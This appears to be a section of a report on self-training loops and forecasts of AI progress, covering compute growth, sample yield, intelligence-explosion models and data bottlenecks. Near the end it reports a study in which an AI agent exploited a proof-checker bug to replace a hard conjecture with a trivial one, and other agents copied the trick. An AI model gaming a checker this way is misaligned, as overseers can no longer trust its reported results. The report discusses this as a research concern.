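Work outside the training loop also takes time and compute. In *ImproveAnyTask*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent up to 24 hours or three rounds, with the equivalent of eight H20 GPUs, to improve a four-billion-parameter model on a chosen task. The time limit covered research, data preparation, evaluation, training and failed attempts. Across 11 tasks, the average score rose by 18.3 points for a pre-trained model and by 12.0 for a version already trained to follow instructions, though the latter lost two points on one knowledge test. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, ran the process, so these gains don't show what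 a model could achieve with only its own samples.

Checks also take time, and spending more money can't always shorten them. Each round needs the model from the previous one, so if a check takes a month, 20 rounds take at least 20 months, no matter how many samples the developer checks in parallel.

### When fewer, better samples win

Cheng, Clark and Richardson give a simple formula for comparing cheap samples with expensive ones. If a sample is valid with probability E, a valid sample is useful with probability Q, and each sample costs c, then a budget of B yields on average

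Y = Q × E × B / c

useful samples. Suppose a cheap method costs 1 per sample, with 10% of its samples valid and 5% of those useful. A careful method costs 10, with 90% valid and 20% of those useful. With a budget of 1,000, the cheap method produces 1,000 samples and five useful ones, while the careful method produces 100 samples and 18 useful ones.

They use this argument to defend Genesys's slow, unit-by-unit method, but their measurements make the case less clear. The full system turned 92 of 100 proposals into valid code at an average token cost of 15.0. Without unit-by-unit writing, it turned 73 into valid code at an average of 7.9. That is 6.1 valid designs per 100 units of token cost for the full system and 9.2 for the simpler one. Unit-by-unit writing therefore produces more useful designs per unit of token cost only if its valid designs are at least 1.5 times as likely to be useful.

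That is plausible, since the full system wrote 181 lines of code per design on average, compared with 75, and the simpler versions often produced trivial designs. The case is stronger if the training test that each valid design goes through takes far more compute than writing the code. Saving compute on the writing then hardly matters, and the developer gains most from sending fewer useless designs to be tested.

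Training on valid samples can make a model worse. Li and colleagues trained their starting model on about 43,000 proof steps from formal versions of two mathematics textbooks. Lean accepts these steps, but the model became worse at proving theorems, apparently because their style differed from that of the proofs it could already find. Training on proofs that the model had found itself worked much better. Li and colleagues then trained the model to prefer steps that had led to a finished proof over steps that had failed or led nowhere. With the smallest search budget, this raised the success rate from 28.75% to 37.75%.

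The best source of samples can change during a run. Arnal and colleagues compared their network with a program that uses less compute and makes small changes to known triangulations. On larger shapes, the network found more distinct triangulations in the same number of attempts, but running the network first and then using the program to explore around what it had found did better than either alone. In terms of the yield formula, the network justified its extra compute while it was still finding new regions, after which the program could fill them in.

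## What the results imply for forecasts of AI progress

A proof that a self-training loop can reach a target doesn't establish whether it will take a month or ten thousand years. To estimate a date, a forecaster also has to know how much compute the target requires, how fast the available compute grows and how long each round lasts.

### From a reachable target to a date

Suppose a developer can afford to train a model to solve problems with 100-step solutions and wants it to solve longer ones. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, counting better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for compute per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10.

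The table shows how long the developer would have to wait for enough compute under two possible growth rates. In the polynomial case, the compute needed grows with the square of the solution's length. In the exponential case, every ten extra steps multiply the compute by ten, which is roughly what happens if each step succeeds 80% of the time and the checker marks only the finished solution.

| Solution length | Polynomial cost | Exponential cost |
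|---|---|---|
| 110 steps | 1 month | 1 year |
| 200 steps | 7 months | 10 years |
| 1,000 steps | 2 years | 90 years |
| 10,000 steps | 4 years | 990 years |

Both curves give a finite amount of compute for every length, so every length is reachable in the theorems' sense. But compute can't grow tenfold a year for close to 90 years, so 1,000 steps is unreachable in practice on the exponential curve.

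The shape of the curve matters more here than the growth rate of compute. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take 3.3 years on the polynomial curve and 150 years on the exponential one.

The same compute requirement can also look polynomial or exponential, depending on how the forecaster describes the target. In *Spend Wisely*, the worst-case compute is polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the shortfall from the attainable optimum. But each tenfold cut in the shortfall multiplies the compute by 100, so the compute is exponential in the number of such cuts. If available compute grows tenfold a year, each cut takes two years.

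The time per round can also push the date back. If the 1,000-step target takes 30 rounds of a month each, the loop needs at least two and a half years to reach it, even though the polynomial curve allows it after two.

### How short the rounds can get

Some forecasts describe an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems and their ability rises very rapidly. In the most extreme mathematical models, ability becomes infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this can't happen unless the time each round of improvement takes approaches zero.

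The usual models treat improvement as continuous. Suppose ability A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. It reaches infinity after exactly one year. If the improvement instead arrives in yearly rounds, with each round adding A², ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. It grows extremely fast but is still finite after any number of years.

To reach infinity by a certain date, a loop must complete infinitely many rounds before that date. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers that run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. The infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

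Rounds that shrink more slowly, taking 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, don't have this effect. The first 1,000 rounds take 7.5 years and the first million take 14.4, but the total grows without limit. By Ord's theorem, ability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the round times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one.

A forecaster still shouldn't find the absence of a mathematical infinity reassuring. Ord compares two loops, and the figures below assume that each has a starting ability of 1 and a first round of one year. In the first loop, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies ability by 2^A, where A is the current ability. Ability never reaches infinity at a finite date, but it exceeds 10^619 after four rounds, or just over two years. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to ability. Ability reaches infinity after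 about 101 years, but rises by only about 14 in the first 13 or 14 years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that round times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are already short, such as an agent rewriting its own prompts and tools, but they improve only a small part of the system. Designing a new pretraining method takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines takes decades. If round times reach a minimum and each round raises ability by a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential. It later flattens if ability approaches a ceiling, which could result from a lack of training data. Ord adds that even making AI research ten times faster would be dangerous, because it would fit a decade of progress into each year.

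The formal results on self-training loops measure progress in rounds and mostly don't address Ord's premise about how long each round takes. But if the sample budget needs to grow each round, very short rounds are harder to achieve. If a developer doubles the samples every round and compute grows tenfold a year, the loop can complete only about 3.3 rounds a year in the long run. Rounds would keep getting shorter only if effective compute doubled in less and less time.

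### How strong the feedback is

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues mainly ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires each improvement in AI to help produce another that is at least as large in percentage terms.

They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Their condition is

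return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both roughly triple each year, so the return is 1. The last factor, 6.5, comes from the observed relationship between ECI scores and training compute. A tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 15 ECI points.

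With these values, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by 0.065 points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, 0.065 points add about 1%. With a return of 1, this extra effort produces another 1% gain in efficiency, so 15% per point is the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain per point by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, in a survey published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, while 15% per point would have produced a gain of more than ninefold.

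Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that current feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration, but they stress that the calculation is rough. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and they think it is very likely too high. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

The return to research is also uncertain. The threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency is an estimate for pretraining alone, and another estimate cited in the paper puts growth for the whole training process at tenfold a year. The table shows the results of using these alternatives in the paper's formula, with the growth of research effort kept at threefold. These results aren't in the paper.

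| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Twofold productivity gain | Fourfold productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Tenfold a year | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most optimistic combination is above 1, but that one case shows that the conclusion depends on poorly measured quantities. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the most recent points have added more than the earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that its models used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This self-reported figure suggests that AI has become much more useful for research, but also that research effort is growing faster than threefold, which would lower the return to research.

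The formal results can't provide any of these numbers, but they support the distinction Cunningham and colleagues draw between narrow and broad abilities. AI could improve rapidly at optimising algorithms, where tests quickly show which version is better, without improving much at work that is harder to judge. The convergence theorems likewise guarantee progress only on what the checker measures.

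The results on ceilings give a reason to doubt the 6.5 figure, which assumes that ability keeps rising at the same rate as efficiency improves. Gains on any fixed test must eventually shrink. So far, ECI scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, so the trend gives no sign of when a slowdown might begin.

### Whether data will run short

Another possibility is that AI research speeds up but runs out of useful training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage would slow a software-driven acceleration without stopping it. In this scenario, AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates even though the supply of hardware grows slowly. The essay separates three things that a developer may lack:

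- **Quantity** means more data of a kind the developer already has, such as extra programming exercises of the same difficulty.
- **Quality** means better examples of skills that the data already cover, such as expert solutions to hard mathematics problems.
- **Coverage** means data on missing knowledge or skills, such as how to operate factory machines.

Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much during the acceleration, because software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and because researchers can reuse one data set in many experiments. But some of what looks like better software may be better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that better data explains most algorithmic progress, and Forethought thinks it plausible that better data explains a large part of the measured gains.

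The quality of training examples is a more serious problem. Developers can now pay experts for demonstrations or build exercises from existing software, but once AI surpasses the best human work, it will have to create better examples than any it has seen. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, because a model can think for longer before writing an example, and because making a difficult problem and checking its answer are often easier than solving it.

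Coverage becomes a problem when AI invents new techniques. Today's models can work with the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, partly because they have trained on millions of human-written explanations and programs that use it. A new technique would have no such body of material, and a few papers wouldn't be enough for a model that needs many examples. AI might therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on its own inventions. Forethought calls the resources needed to overcome this a "paradigm tax".

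According to Forethought, neither problem would prevent acceleration if it makes every later step harder by about the same factor. Suppose successive improvements would take 12, 6 and 3 months without data problems. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates. But if the delay factor doubles with each step, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, every step takes 18 months and progress no longer accelerates.

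The formal results and experiments weaken the premise of a constant factor. On a fixed task, each further reduction in the shortfall usually takes more samples than the last. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, a fixed checker also helped stronger models less than weaker ones. These findings don't refute Forethought's argument, because Forethought expects AI to improve the learning methods and the checkers as well.

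There is good evidence that a model can create better data than people can where the checker is exact, as in board games and formal mathematics. But a model cannot learn facts it lacks just by thinking for longer, because of the data processing inequality.

Forethought accepts that AI would need new data to learn most real jobs, even after a software acceleration. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, they would collect over 300 years of experience per occupation. Forethought expects AI to have learned a much more efficient way of using such data by then, and to automate most work in competitive industries within a year. It reasons that learning methods transfer well between fields even when trained models don't. AlphaZero's method, for example, works for both chess and Go, although a network trained on one can't play the other. The formal results don't test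 this premise, because they cover fixed learning methods, and they don't address whether companies would share their data.

Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the acceleration take more than twice as long. It is less confident about compute, because some software improvements work only alongside larger training runs, and it thinks this could plausibly prevent the acceleration altogether.

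### Self-generated data beyond human level

Genewein and colleagues treat self-generated data as one of several routes from human-level AI to systems that outperform large organisations of people. A model uses extra computation to produce good answers, proofs or tools, and the next model trains on them. They report that later stages of training, often built on synthetic reinforcement learning tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. They give no figures for this, and most of them work at an AI lab, Google DeepMind.

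Forecasters describe several obstacles to progress through self-training and treat the size of each as an open question. One is the "data wall". Demand for training text is growing faster than the supply of useful new human writing, and high-quality text may run out later this decade. Nobody knows how much of the gap generated data can fill, or whether more capable models would avoid the deterioration seen in current ones. The results on model collapse support the worry about deterioration, and the results on checkers support part of the proposed solution.

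The lack of a good checker is another obstacle, which Genewein and colleagues call the "Evaluation Problem". No existing test can quickly measure general ability far above human level, and strong optimisation tends to find flaws in whatever test the developer uses. They describe a study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the automated proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, although some objected and tried to alert the organisers.

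The earlier results on biased checkers strongly support this concern. Genewein and colleagues suggest automating the creation of tests, or judging AI by its progress on open scientific problems. But scientific results are slow and infrequent, so a self-training loop would have little to learn from in each round.

A more speculative obstacle is the "abstraction barrier". Current models learn mostly from concepts people have already put into words, and they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton in that text. They think such a model would be very unlikely to work out general relativity.

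A self-training loop depends on what the model can already generate, which gives some support to the idea that there is a barrier to AI forming new concepts. This doesn't prove that the barrier exists, because training on simpler problems may make the model more likely to generate a new idea. Even if AI can form new concepts, it may have to test them in physical experiments, which would set a minimum time for each round.

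### Losses inside the loop

The language-model researcher Nathan Lambert is more sceptical about acceleration in his Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*. He agrees that AI is becoming central to building new AI and expects rapid progress in the near term, but he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He says runaway self-improvement requires a loop that can keep going by itself, produces larger gains each time and doesn't lose efficiency. He thinks friction will undermine all three conditions.

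One source of friction is that AI can automate only a narrow part of research. An agent can reduce a single measure of error, but a leading model has to do well on many measures, and users may not find a more accurate model more useful. Lambert compares the current excitement to the excitement around AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of machine-learning models. AutoML never changed how he worked during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022. The formal results support the concern about narrow measures, but they don't show how much of research has a good enough checker.

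Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a task that can't run in parallel limits how much faster the whole task can get. If that part is 10% of the work, 30 agents make the task 7.7 times faster, and 10,000 agents make it only 10 times faster. Agents built on the same model also tend to suggest similar solutions, which the results on correlated samples support. Varied tasks or different models would reduce the problem.

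The last source of friction is that people decide how to divide a company's money and compute. Lambert considers this a smaller obstacle, but one that better models won't remove. The mathematics of self-training loops is not relevant to it.

Whether progress is linear or exponential also depends on the scale. Ord's example is chess, where programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every year improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in odds. Lambert's essay doesn't name a scale for its forecast of linear progress, so the same future results could count for or against it.
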